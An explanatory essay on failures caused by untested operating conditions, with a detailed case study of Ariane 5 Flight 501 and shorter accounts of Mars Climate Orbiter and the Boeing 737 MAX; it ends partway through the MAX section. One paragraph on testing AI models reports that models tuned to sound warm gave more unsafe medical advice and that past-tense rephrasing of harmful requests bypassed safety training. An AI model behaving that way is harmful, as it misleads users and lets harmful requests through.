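# Engineering failures from untested operating conditions, from Ariane 5 Flight 501 to AI deployment

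## What counts as a failure from untested operating conditions

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, swerved off course about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the report of the inquiry board chaired by Lions (1996), traced the loss to navigation software that had worked on the older Ariane 4 but could not handle the new rocket's faster build-up of horizontal speed.

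Airliners and trading systems have failed in a similar way. A system passes extensive tests, or works for years, and then fails because its use has put it in a situation that nobody had tried. Three tests decide whether a failure belongs to this class:

1. There was real evidence, from testing or from past use, that the component worked.
2. In use, the component met a condition that lay outside that evidence.
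3. The component would have gone on working had that condition not changed.

The requirement for real evidence excludes equipment that nobody checked properly. If a firm ships software without trying it and the software breaks on the first day, the failure needs little explanation. Flight 501 is more puzzling. Its navigation unit had gone through rigorous equipment tests, some harsher than Ariane 5 was expected to need, and units of the same type had flown on Ariane 4 without any such failure. But the evidence did not cover Ariane 5's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory, because nobody had run the unit through them.

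The last item on the list is whether the untested condition caused the failure. Every flight takes place on a date, and in weather, that no test reproduced exactly, so some untested condition is present at every failure. For Flight 501, the evidence that an untested condition made the difference is very clear. Lions reported that on Ariane 4's trajectory, the number that stopped the software could not reach its limit, with an adequate margin to spare. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) concluded in *Design by Contract* that the engineers' earlier analysis, which had ruled out an excessive value, was right for Ariane 4 but did not hold for Ariane 5.

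### Operating conditions and tested conditions

For a hospital pump that feeds a drug into a patient's vein, the operating conditions are everything about its use that can affect its behaviour. They include the dose a nurse types in (an input), the temperature of the ward and the electrical noise from nearby machines (the environment), the software version and settings (the configuration), the hours since the last restart (the running time), and the training and habits of the staff. The tested conditions are those under which there is evidence, from tests or past use, that the pump works.

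Tests always cover only a small part of the possible operating conditions. If only ten conditions mattered and each could take ten values, there would be ten billion combinations, and a machine that tried a thousand every second would need almost four months to test them all. Real conditions vary continuously and occur in sequences, so the true number is far larger.

Engineers therefore test at chosen points and reason about the conditions in between. According to *Product Verification*, a chapter of NASA's systems engineering handbook, a test yields data at discrete points and under controlled conditions. This reasoning works well for a steel beam, since a beam that carries ten tonnes will carry five. It is much less reliable for software. A program that stores a signed whole number in 16 bits can hold 32,767 but not 32,768, and its performance does not gradually decline as the number approaches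 that limit. Deciding how far test results apply beyond the tested conditions is thus partly a judgement, and competent people can get it wrong. What a good record proves also depends on the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of condition occurs in use.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a product meets its specification, the written statement of what a component must do and in which conditions, and validation checks whether that specification suits the product's use. NASA's *Product Validation* chapter describes verification as proof that "the product was done right" and validation as proof that "the right product was done". In a presentation for a symposium of the International Council on Systems Engineering, Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) applied both checks to the requirements as well as to the finished product.

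| | Requirements | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Are they well made, for instance correct and complete? | Does objective evidence show that the product meets them? |
| Validation | Do they describe what the customer needs? | Does the product meet the need when typical operators use it in a typical setting? |

In verification testing, as NASA describes it, engineers and technicians generally use instruments in a controlled environment to measure the product against its approved requirements. In validation testing, typical users try the product in realistic or simulated conditions, and the results are compared with the concept of operations, a document that describes how people will use the system.

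A component can pass every verification test and still fail in use, because the tests check only what the specification requires. The specification is based on how its writers expect the component to be used, so a condition missing from their expectations is neither specified nor tested. In the Ariane 5 project, the partners agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the navigation unit's requirements. The Lions report gave this omission as the main reason nobody ran the ground test that would have exposed the fault.

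Specifications can also omit a component's own limits. The specification for the Ariane unit listed no restrictions arising from how it was programmed. Jézéquel and Meyer noted that the crucial limit appeared in an obscure part of a mission document but nowhere in the code. An engineer reusing the code for a new rocket would therefore find no limit in it to check the new trajectory against.

Good validation often catches what verification misses, but it also depends on foresight. NASA's validation testing covers the environments and operations that engineers expect, and even its qualification testing covers only the worst cases in the requirements. If the people who plan the validation share the mistaken understanding behind the specification, they will miss the same condition. For products that pass verification and then fail validation, NASA's advice is to improve that understanding by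 developing a solid concept of operations early, continuing to refine it, and talking to users often enough to find the scenarios that matter.

Reuse makes the mistake easier to make. NASA requires verification of reused products too, and it accepts similarity to an earlier product as one kind of supporting analysis. That analysis is sound only if the similarity covers the conditions of use as well as the design. In *Testing component-based software*, Weyuker (1998) warned that developers need to validate a reused component in its new environment, and that the expense may reduce the savings they expected from reuse.

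### Failures that fall outside the class

Wear-out is the easiest kind of failure to distinguish from failures caused by untested operating conditions. A bearing that cracks after years of ordinary turning fails because the bearing itself has changed, while its conditions of use may have stayed the same. Designers expect this and set a service life so that the part is replaced in time. Software, as Lions pointed out, expresses a detailed design and does not fail in the way that a mechanical system does. However, running time is also an operating condition, so some software failures can resemble wear-out. A program that stops after a hundred hours because a stored number has grown too large counts as a failure from untested conditions if nobody had tested it for that long. Unlike a worn bearing, the program's code is unchanged, and a restart fixes the problem.

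A failure does not belong in this category if the people responsible knew they were leaving the tested conditions and went ahead anyway. A captain who runs an engine above its rated power to escape a storm, and wrecks it, has knowingly taken a risk. Engineering organisations routinely take such risks; NASA asks project managers and systems engineers to decide which are acceptable given cost and schedule. In a failure from untested conditions, the people responsible believe that their evidence covers the case. Outsiders may struggle to establish afterwards what people believed, but the record for Ariane 5 is good enough. The partners deliberately left three variables in the software without protection against excessive values because they thought that physical limits or a large safety margin ruled such values out.

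That leaves defects that ordinary conditions trigger, and the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, a NASA spacecraft that vanished on arrival at Mars on 23 September 1999, is mostly of this kind. The spacecraft fired small thrusters from time to time to keep its flywheels within their working range, and each firing pushed it slightly off course. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traced the loss to the units in the ground software that told navigators how large these pushes were. The software gave the thrusters' impulse in pound-seconds, but the file's specification called for newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated the effect of the firings by a factor of 4.45. They had planned a closest approach of 226 km above the planet. The reconstruction afterwards gave 57 km, and the investigators thought 80 km was the lowest the orbiter could survive.

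Mars Climate Orbiter's ground software produced wrong output whatever the conditions. File format errors kept the navigators from using the data for the first four months of the flight. When they began using it in April 1999, the figures looked anomalous within a week. There was also little prior evidence that the software worked, because end-to-end testing apparently never took place. The specification gave the correct units, but the code did not follow it, so this was a failure of verification. On Ariane 5, the supplier followed the specification, but the specification did not include the rocket's trajectory.

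Even so, an unforeseen condition played a part in the orbiter's loss. The navigators expected a craft much like Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier orbiter with symmetrical solar arrays. The new orbiter's array was lopsided, so the pressure of sunlight turned it more strongly, and its thrusters had to fire 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. NASA's investigators attributed the trajectory error to the extra firings combined with the wrong units. If the error had grown in proportion to the number of firings, a tenth as many would have brought the orbiter in about 17 km too low instead of 170, easily high enough to survive. This assumption is crude, since the effect of each firing depends on its timing and direction. But the estimate suggests that the units defect might have done no harm on the mission the navigators expected, and to that extent the orbiter resembles Ariane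 5 after all.

Most real cases are untidy in this way. The evidence may be strong for one part of a system and weak for the part that failed. A condition may lie far outside the tests or barely past their edge, and one engineer may have known about it while the rest did not. Often the failure had several necessary causes. For cases like the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the 2012 trading loss at the American firm Knight Capital, it is therefore more useful to judge how well each case fits the three criteria, and where it fits worst, than to give a plain yes or no.

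### How developers test AI models

An AI model has neither a full specification nor readable code behind its behaviour. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that, instead of writing explicit instructions, developers train a model on a very large number of examples, adjusting the strengths of its internal connections (its weights) until its outputs improve. The training objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, captures only part of what the developers want, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. Testing before release therefore relies heavily on trying the model out. Developers run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and arrange adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. They may also let a limited group use it on trial. Bengio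 and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025, found that results from such tests do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. In one experiment they cite, language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable models. In another, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense got it past a model's safety training. Prediction is harder still for agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent's operating conditions depend partly on its own earlier actions, which change the web pages, files and accounts it meets next.

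## Ariane 5 Flight 501 and software reused on a new trajectory

Ariane 5's navigation unit, called an inertial reference system, came from Ariane 4 almost unchanged, including its software. Its laser gyroscopes and accelerometers sense how the rocket turns and accelerates, and its computer uses their signals to calculate the rocket's velocity and attitude (the direction it points). A separate on-board computer uses these figures to swivel the engine nozzles and keep the rocket on course. Flight 501 carried two units with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran in parallel so that the on-board computer could switch to it if the active unit failed.

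Both units stopped within a fraction of a second of each other. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, put the loss at about 1.9 billion French francs (roughly 370 million US dollars) and the delay to the programme at a year.

### From ignition to break-up

On the morning of the launch, poor visibility held the countdown at seven minutes before ignition until the weather improved. Lions and his colleagues on the inquiry board found nothing in the weather or the launch preparations that contributed to the failure. Their times run from H0, the command to ignite the main engine, and the rocket left the pad about seven seconds after that. The flight was normal until H0 + 36 seconds. Then the following happened:

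1. Both inertial units were still running an alignment function, a piece of software that is useful only while the rocket stands on the pad. One of its results was a number called horizontal bias, or BH, which depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses.
2. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so BH grew far larger than the engineers had expected. The software calculated BH as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format with room for enormous values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can go no higher than 32,767. At H0 + 36.7 seconds BH in the backup unit no longer fitted. The conversion failed and raised an exception, the signal that a program gives when an operation cannot finish normally.
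3. The exception shut down the backup unit's processor.
4. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit failed in the same way. The on-board computer could not switch to the backup, which had already stopped.
5. The active unit sent diagnostic information down the data line, and the on-board computer processed it as flight data. Read in that way, the figures showed a large error in attitude, although the rocket was pointing where it should. The on-board computer swung the nozzles of the two solid boosters to their extreme position, and slightly later did the same with the main engine's nozzle.
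6. The rocket turned so abruptly that it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees. At about H0 + 39 seconds the aerodynamic loads pulled the boosters away from the main stage, and this triggered the self-destruct system, as its designers intended, at an altitude of about 4 km.

The evidence for this sequence is very strong. The debris fell on mangrove swamp and savanna, but searchers found both inertial units, and investigators read the circumstances of the failure from the units' memories. The Board also ran the units' software on a computer with the trajectory that Flight 501 had actually flown, and the same failure occurred. From H0 + 22 seconds, the hydraulic pressure in the mechanism that moves the main engine's nozzle had also begun to vary about ten times a second. The Board could not fully explain these variations but concluded that they had no bearing on the loss.

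### A function kept from Ariane 4

Before launch, an inertial unit has to determine which way is down and which way is north. The alignment function does this from gravity and the Earth's rotation, assuming that the rocket is standing still at a known place. After liftoff that assumption is false, so the function treats the rocket's movements as sensor errors and produces meaningless results.

The alignment function ran after lift-off because of a requirement more than ten years old. On Ariane 4, the inertial units entered flight mode nine seconds before H0, and four seconds later the launch sequence started events in the rocket that took several hours to reset. A halt in the countdown between those two moments was unlikely, but it would have forced the launch team to realign the units, which took 45 minutes or more and might have outlasted the launch window. The engineers therefore kept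 the function running for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode, long enough for the ground equipment to take back full control of the rocket. The launch team used this feature once, on Flight 33 in 1989.

Ariane 5 has a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature. Its flight mode starts three seconds before H0, so the function was due to stop at about H0 + 47 seconds, roughly ten seconds after it caused the units to fail. The partners had kept the feature for commonality with Ariane 4. The Board presumed they thought it unwise to change software that worked well unless the change was proven necessary.

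Leaving working software unchanged is a reasonable rule because, as Nuseibeh (1997) pointed out in *Ariane 5*, each change can introduce new errors. But the rule protects a system only if its operating conditions also stay the same. The alignment function's behaviour depended on the trajectory as well as the code, and Ariane 5 flew a new trajectory.

### Seven variables and a limit on workload

Programmers can protect a conversion by adding instructions that handle a value too large to fit. These instructions take up processor time, and the project had capped the workload of the inertial unit's computer at 80%. The engineers therefore analysed every operation that could raise an exception to find where protection mattered most. They found seven variables that might cause a failed conversion and protected four of them. BH was one of the three they judged safe to leave unprotected.

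Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data in reaching this conclusion. The Board also found that, when the partners decided to leave BH unprotected, nobody had analysed or fully understood what values it might take while the alignment function ran in flight. Jézéquel and Meyer judged the analysis right for Ariane 4, and its conclusion was true there, but the reasoning behind it seems to have been weaker than they supposed.

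The source code did not directly mention the reasons for leaving the three variables unprotected, and the programme's documentation was very large. The Board concluded that the assumption was in effect hidden from external review, though not deliberately. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to it, which may also have made it look more settled than it was.

### Why an error shut the unit down

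The failed conversion led to the loss of the rocket partly because the system specification required the inertial unit, after any exception, to report the failure on the data line, store the details in memory and stop its processor. Lions wrote that the decision to stop the processor finally proved fatal. A unit cannot usefully restart in flight, because attitude is too difficult to recalculate after a shutdown.

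The instruction makes sense if exceptions come from random hardware faults. A unit with a broken component may send wrong data, so the safest course is to take it out of service and use the backup, which almost certainly works. For example, if a random fault stops each unit on one flight in a thousand, and the two units' faults are independent, both will stop on the same flight only once in a million flights. The Board found that this thinking was common throughout the Ariane programme, which addressed only random hardware failures.

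That calculation does not hold for an error in the software's design. The two units ran the same program and sensed the same motion, so an error that stopped one was almost bound to stop the other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The second unit reduced the risk from a broken component, but not from an excessive BH value. The Board described the outcome as the switch-off of "two still healthy critical units of equipment".

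The Board traced the instruction to shut down to the view that software should be considered correct until shown to be at fault. It favoured assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods demonstrate that it is correct. The Board suggested that the units could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's attitude. This would very probably have worked on Flight 501, because the number that overflowed belonged to a function whose results no longer mattered.

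Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, objected that sending best estimates could have obscured the random faults that the original design was so concerned with. Under a general rule of continued operation, a unit with a damaged gyroscope would also keep sending figures, and the on-board computer would need some way to tell that they were wrong. Shutdown is better than continued operation if most errors come from hardware, but not if most come from software. The Ariane designers did not compare the two options because they had not considered software errors.

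Le Lann noticed a further flaw in the designers' tacit assumption that a failed unit would stop transmitting. The active unit instead sent its diagnostic message on the line that normally carried flight data, and the on-board computer had no separate task for handling error messages. Le Lann conceded that correcting this would not have saved Flight 501, which would still have had no guidance, but he regarded it as a latent fault that might cause a later loss.

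### What the tests covered

The programme qualified the flight control system at four levels: individual equipment, the on-board computer's software, assembled stages, and the system as a whole. Each level was supposed to check what the previous one could not, so that together they would cover everything.

The supplier of the inertial unit could not reproduce the accelerations of a launch on a test bench, so a complete test in the flight environment would have required a flight. Lions described a ground test that comes close, in which engineers put the unit on a turntable that imitates the rocket's rotations and replace the accelerometers' output with simulated signals calculated from the predicted flight. The Board was definite that this test would have exposed the fault, whether done by the supplier or at acceptance, but the specification left out the trajectory and so did not require the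 supplier to run it.

The other main opportunity came in the system tests at the Functional Simulation Facility, on the site of the industrial architect, the company responsible for the rocket as a whole. Engineers there ran many closed-loop tests of the complete flight, in which a component's outputs affect its next inputs, as in real use. A command to move a nozzle, for example, changed the simulated rocket's path and hence the signals that followed. The engineers tested the planned trajectory, trajectories disturbed by the atmosphere or by faults in the rocket's performance, and equipment failures. Much of the equipment was real, but specially written software replaced the two inertial units. In *Ariane 501* (1996), its response to the inquiry, the European Space Agency (ESA) acknowledged that the simulations had not taken the alignment function into account.

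Some open-loop tests included a real inertial unit and the on-board computer, but they apparently checked only the electrical connections and basic communication between the two.

| Occasion | Inertial unit | Ariane 5 trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment tests | Real | No |
| Open-loop tests with the on-board computer | Real | Apparently not |
| Closed-loop tests of the whole flight | Software substitute | Yes |
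| Flight 501 | Real | Yes |

The launch itself was therefore the first time that a real unit met the new trajectory. This had not been the original plan. When the project defined its approach to testing, it decided to include the real units in the closed-loop tests and to feed them simulated signals in place of both gyroscopes and accelerometers. The alternative, a table that could rotate the unit about three axes, was more accurate but quite expensive. Either method would have exercised the unit's complete software. In 1992 the project reversed its decision, for four reasons:

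- The units should count as fully qualified by the equipment tests.
- The on-board computer's navigation depends critically on precise measurements, and the electronics that generated the test signals could not achieve that precision.
- Engineers can simulate a unit's failure modes only with a model.
- The inertial unit works in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which would have complicated the connection and might have reduced precision further.

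The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still thought the decision risky. It said a system test should show that the whole system suits its particular use, and that the project could not safely assume this from separate tests of the unit or from its service on Ariane 4. The Board thought it would have been better to accept a less accurate simulation and demonstrate the precision of the guidance by analysis. The arguments about precision and failure modes support using a model in many of the runs, but they do not explain leaving the real unit out of all of them.

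The claim that the units were already qualified was a weaker argument. Under the Board's rule, a simulator may replace real equipment only after a careful check that earlier tests have fully covered what the substitution leaves out. The equipment tests had not covered the Ariane 5 trajectory because the specification omitted it, and the system tests then left out the real equipment because it had passed the equipment tests.

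Reviews by partners and external experts at every level might have found the gap. The Board credited the reviews with resolving thousands of problems, but it named the review process as a contributory factor because the reviewers did not fully analyse the limits of the alignment software or realise that the tests could not expose them. The Board was a little more cautious about the system tests than about the equipment test, saying that the failure "could have been detected" if the system tests had included the real units.

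### The dispute over the lesson

The Board attributed the loss to specification and design errors in the inertial unit's software, together with inadequate analysis and testing. Computer scientists soon disagreed about how to interpret this, and Nuseibeh found that the interpretations he had heard varied by profession. Programmers blamed the conversion, designers the shutdown, requirements engineers a function that served no requirement, test engineers the missing test, and project managers weak reviews. He thought these were all valid and added his own view that leaving BH unprotected was the right decision when the partners made it, but became wrong when the requirements changed and nobody looked at it again.

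Jézéquel and Meyer proposed a more specific remedy, which they call design by contract. Every routine has a written precondition stating what must be true before it runs and a postcondition stating what must be true afterward. They argued that the conversion of BH should have had a precondition setting a maximum value. Some languages, such as Meyer's own Eiffel, can check these conditions automatically while a program runs. Jézéquel and Meyer thought such checks might have caught the error in testing, but they put more emphasis on human reviewers, who would have compared the precondition with Ariane 5's requirements and seen the mismatch. They thought the method would probably have prevented the crash.

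Garlington, who had written flight control software for military aircraft, disputed that answer. For reviewers to catch the fault, Garlington argued, five things had to go right:

1. The programmers had to write the precondition, and write it correctly.
2. The reviewers had to have the expertise to see the problem.
3. They had to read the code as well as the other documents.
4. They had to pick out this condition from many others and work through the calculation behind it.
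5. They had to have the Ariane 5 trajectory.

He also showed that the sample precondition in Jézéquel and Meyer's article would have missed the fault. It checked a number that was already an integer, but the failure occurred during the conversion to an integer. It also set no lower limit, although a large negative number would not have fit either. This may be a harsh test of a sketch in a short article, but the mistakes show how easy it is to get such a condition wrong, even with the accident report available.

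The Board's findings weaken at least one of Garlington's five doubts. He thought the programmers might never have written the precondition because they considered an excessive value improbable. But the project had examined every risky operation and listed BH among seven variables that might fail, so its engineers knew the limit existed and could have written it down with little extra work. The Board also said that a declaration of the unit's operating restrictions would have identified the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. It wanted such declarations to be mandatory for every mission-critical device. This is close to what Jézéquel and Meyer were asking for, though it requires no particular programming language.

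Garlington's doubt about the trajectory is much harder to answer. The supplier's reviewers would have had a limit for BH but nothing to compare it with. The industrial architect's reviewers had the trajectory, but their company had agreed to leave it out of the specification, and they might not have questioned that decision.

Checks during the flight would have achieved even less. Jézéquel and Meyer themselves thought that the workload limit would probably have ruled them out. Garlington added that such a check raises an exception when it fails, which is what already happened on Flight 501. The inertial unit detected its error immediately, but its specification then required the processor to shut down.

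The Board had described a feasible ground test that would have exposed the fault, so Jézéquel and Meyer were wrong to deny that the loss was really a testing error. They argued that no one can test everything and that the only fully realistic test is a launch. An earlier draft of Garlington's *Critique of "The lessons of Ariane"* (1997) gave two good reasons to expect that an integrated test would have caught the fault. The fault appeared on a normal flight with no earlier failure, so any sensible test plan would have included the conditions that caused it. It also caused a complete shutdown, which nobody watching the test could have missed.

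Jézéquel partly retreated in a reply published alongside comments by Dewar, a strong advocate of Ada, the language of the inertial unit's software. The article was only meant to raise awareness, Jézéquel said, and contracts were neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent the loss. He wrote that it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context, which is a much better claim than "probably yes". Dewar did not object to precise interfaces, but he found the argument for Eiffel unconvincing. He observed that a disaster like this is a chain of events, and that correcting any one of them would have avoided it.

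Le Lann attributed the failure to system engineering, which divides a large problem into modules and works out what each must do, rather than to software engineering, which builds a module to a given specification. The possible range of BH follows from the rocket's horizontal velocity, so in his view a software engineer has no authority over it and cannot be expected to guess it. He argued that if a chip with the same shortage of space had done the conversion, the rocket would still have crashed and the Board would have called it a hardware design error. For Le Lann, the real faults came earlier, when nobody listed the external quantities on which the system depended, with their ranges for Ariane 5, stated that alignment should stop at lift-off, or specified the ways in which an inertial unit might fail. He proposed a method that requires engineers to prove the overall design correct before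 anyone implements it.

The record supports much of this. The supplier built what its specification asked for, and only people who knew Ariane 5's preparation sequence could have known that the alignment function was useless after lift-off. But Le Lann's account differs from the Board's in places. He wrote that the value of BH determined the commands to the nozzles, whereas Lions described BH as an internal result of the alignment function. The diagnostic data moved the nozzles. Le Lann also said that the Board had looked almost exclusively at software engineering, but the Board asked for complete system tests, trajectory data in specifications, the industrial architect's participation in software reviews and clearer authority among the partners. All of these concern the system as a whole.

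In a later essay, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, Le Lann went further and argued that the loss had a single cause, the failure to specify that alignment should end at lift-off. He joked that the partners had unintentionally built an "Ariane 4.5", a rocket with Ariane 5's technology and Ariane 4's need for alignment in flight. The accident could not have happened with the function switched off, but it also required the unprotected conversion and the rule that stopped the processor. The missing specification came first in the causal chain, so it is a sensible place to look for a remedy, but that does not make it the only cause.

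Le Lann's proofs would also have needed the right inputs. If the partners had supplied Ariane 4's trajectory, or none, a proof could have been valid and the rocket would still have been lost. Le Lann would answer that a rigorous method requires engineers to ask for the range of every external quantity, so they cannot agree to leave one out. That is plausible, though Flight 501 cannot confirm it, and Le Lann accepted that such methods were too new in 1996 for anyone to be blamed for not using them.

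The supplier knew how large BH could get before the conversion failed, and the industrial architect knew the trajectory that would determine how large it got. A contract would have recorded the limit, and a better specification would have recorded the trajectory, but someone would still have had to calculate whether BH would exceed the limit on that trajectory. A closed-loop test with the real unit would have exposed the fault without anyone having to suspect BH, which matters because every partner had ruled the fault out.

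### Recommendations and the flights that followed

The Board made 14 recommendations. Four of them answer the failure directly:

- **R1:** switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off and, more generally, run no software in flight unless the flight needs it.
- **R2:** build a test facility with as much real equipment as technically feasible, feed it realistic data, and run complete closed-loop tests before any mission.
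- **R3:** do not allow any sensor to stop sending its best available data.
- **R10:** include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements.

R1, R3 and R10 each close a gap that the accident revealed. R2 is broader because it could catch faults that nobody has thought of. Under R5, engineers would identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it will receive, and check those assumptions against the restrictions on the equipment. Such a check might have found the problem with BH on paper, provided the reviewers had the trajectory.

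ESA said it would act on all the recommendations. It would switch off or block the alignment function after lift-off, change the inertial unit so that a fault no longer shut down the processor, and run simulated real trajectories through the unit's electronics. It also planned deliberate overlaps between successive tests at equipment, stage and system level. This is perhaps the most useful change, because the old scheme had assigned each check to a single level, so when one level left out the trajectory, no other level covered it. ESA also wanted system engineers to learn how the equipment behaves, including when it fails, and equipment engineers to learn how the rocket uses it.

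According to Le Lann, the next two flights, 502 and 503, succeeded with the alignment function inhibited after lift-off. He pointed out that their success did not depend on correcting the alignment code, since that code was no longer running when it could do harm. Experts who had inspected the rest of the software told him they had found errors there too, none of them fatal. He noted that Ariane 4 had flown very successfully with such errors for more than ten years.

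## The Boeing 737 MAX and a flight-control function whose role grew

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed shortly after take-off within five months of each other, killing everyone aboard. Lion Air flight 610, carrying 189 people, fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, carrying 157, crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019. On both flights, a sensor on the left side of the aircraft gave a false reading, and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

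The 737 MAX needed MCAS, unlike the function left running on Ariane 5, but Boeing enlarged its role late in development and never tested with pilots the kind of false activation that later caused the crashes. Much of the evidence comes from three American publications. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both accident investigations, examines Boeing's safety analysis in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the work of specialists from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on interviews and internal Boeing emails. Democratic staff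 wrote it, so its judgements about motive deserve more caution than the documents it quotes.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Airbus had a new, more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design an airliner from scratch in response, so it decided to fit larger, more efficient engines to the existing 737. The 737 sits low, and the engines of the previous generation, the 737 NG, already hung only 17 inches (43 cm) above the ground. Boeing mounted the new engines further forward and higher up so that they would fit.

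This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the oncoming air and a reference line on the wing). Lift increases with this angle up to a point. Beyond that point, the air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the aircraft stalls, losing the lift that holds it up. On the MAX, the new engines and their casings tended to push the nose up further when the angle was already high.

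In the wind-up turn, a high-speed test manoeuvre that the FAA requires, pilots noticed that the resistance slackened as they pulled back on the control column, whereas the FAA wants a smooth transition. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, found them unsatisfactory, and settled on MCAS.

MCAS works by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots can raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing the column, which moves the elevator, a hinged panel at the back of the stabilizer. They can also do so by trimming, which moves the whole stabilizer and lets the aircraft hold its path without constant pressure on the column. Pilots normally trim with switches on the control wheel that run an electric motor, but they can also turn a trim wheel by hand. If the stabilizer is badly out of position, a pilot may not be able to overcome it by pulling on the column.

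### A larger role from March 2016

Boeing first intended MCAS for a high angle of attack at mid Mach numbers (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). It activated only when both the angle and the G-force, the load that builds up in a hard turn, were high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Then Boeing's test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, the programme's leaders approved a version that worked at low Mach numbers and without a high G-force. It could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far.

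The wider range of use mattered as much as the higher limit. When MCAS still required a high G-force, a false angle reading during an ordinary climb should not have set it off, because the G-force would have been close to normal. Once Boeing extended the function to gentle flight, a single false reading was enough. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, wrote that MCAS had gone from "a relatively benign system" to "a much more aggressive system", and asked whether poor communication was part of the reason its consequences went unnoticed.

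On the morning the redesign was approved, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He had told the FAA that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight, a description that was much more accurate for the old version than for the new one. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

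Boeing had a commercial reason to keep MCAS out of the manuals. It wanted 737 NG pilots to be able to move to the MAX after computer-based training, without time in a simulator. Notes from a 2013 meeting show that employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might increase "certification and training impact". They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to the speed trim system, an existing function that also moved the stabilizer. Boeing replied to the committee that it had told the FAA about MCAS many times, had called it new, and had disclosed its extension to low speeds. Both accounts can be true. MCAS was formally part of the speed trim system, but describing it that way still hid how much had changed.

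The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans, or some of the safety documents it submitted, to cover MCAS at low Mach numbers. Information about MCAS was scattered among several documents and reached separate groups within the FAA. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking, including approval of safety documents that covered MCAS, to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The reviewers believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

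They also found that Boeing had based MCAS on data, architecture and assumptions from an earlier aircraft configuration without examining closely enough whether these suited the whole new aircraft. As with Ariane 5's navigation unit, a record on one vehicle stood in for evidence about another. Boeing had already used a function called MCAS on the KC-46, a military tanker based on its 767 airliner, but that version had safeguards which the MAX lacked:

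- It used at least two angle-of-attack sensors.
- It could move the stabilizer only once per activation, and with limited power.
- The pilot could stop it simply by pulling back on the column.

MCAS could have seemed familiar because the tanker had a function with a similar name and purpose. But the reviewers thought the differences were large enough that Boeing should have presented the MAX version to the FAA as novel.

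### How one sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly

The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. MCAS moved the stabilizer to lower the nose when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps (the wing panels that provide extra lift at low speed) were fully retracted, and the sensor's reading exceeded a threshold that depended on the Mach number.

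With a working sensor, the nose would come down, the angle would fall, and MCAS would return the stabilizer to where it had been. With a sensor stuck at a high reading, the angle never appeared to fall. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with their electric trim switches, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

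The 2.5-degree limit therefore applied to each activation, not to the total. If a pilot trimmed back only 1.5 degrees after each activation, the stabilizer would be three degrees out of position after three rounds, although no single movement had exceeded the limit. A pilot making small corrections could therefore appear to be responding correctly while the stabilizer moved further out of position.

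The sensors could fail in ordinary service because they stick out of the fuselage, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. The House committee cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases of damage on American aircraft since the early 1990s, and at least 25 cases in the US, Canada and Europe in which damage set off cockpit alerts or an emergency.

### Four assumptions about pilots

Boeing did consider what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. Manufacturers have to give each possible failure a hazard classification, a severity rating that decides how much proof of safety the FAA demands. The categories are "minor", "major", "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating for a false activation depended heavily on how the crew would react, and the NTSB lists four assumptions that Boeing made about this:

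1. Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted input and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
2. Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
3. The pilot would act immediately to reduce the extra force on the controls, by trimming again or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
4. Trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorised to eliminate or limit the failure.

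Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance. Based on them, Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. Such a failure had to be rare, but Boeing did not have to provide a backup such as a second sensor.

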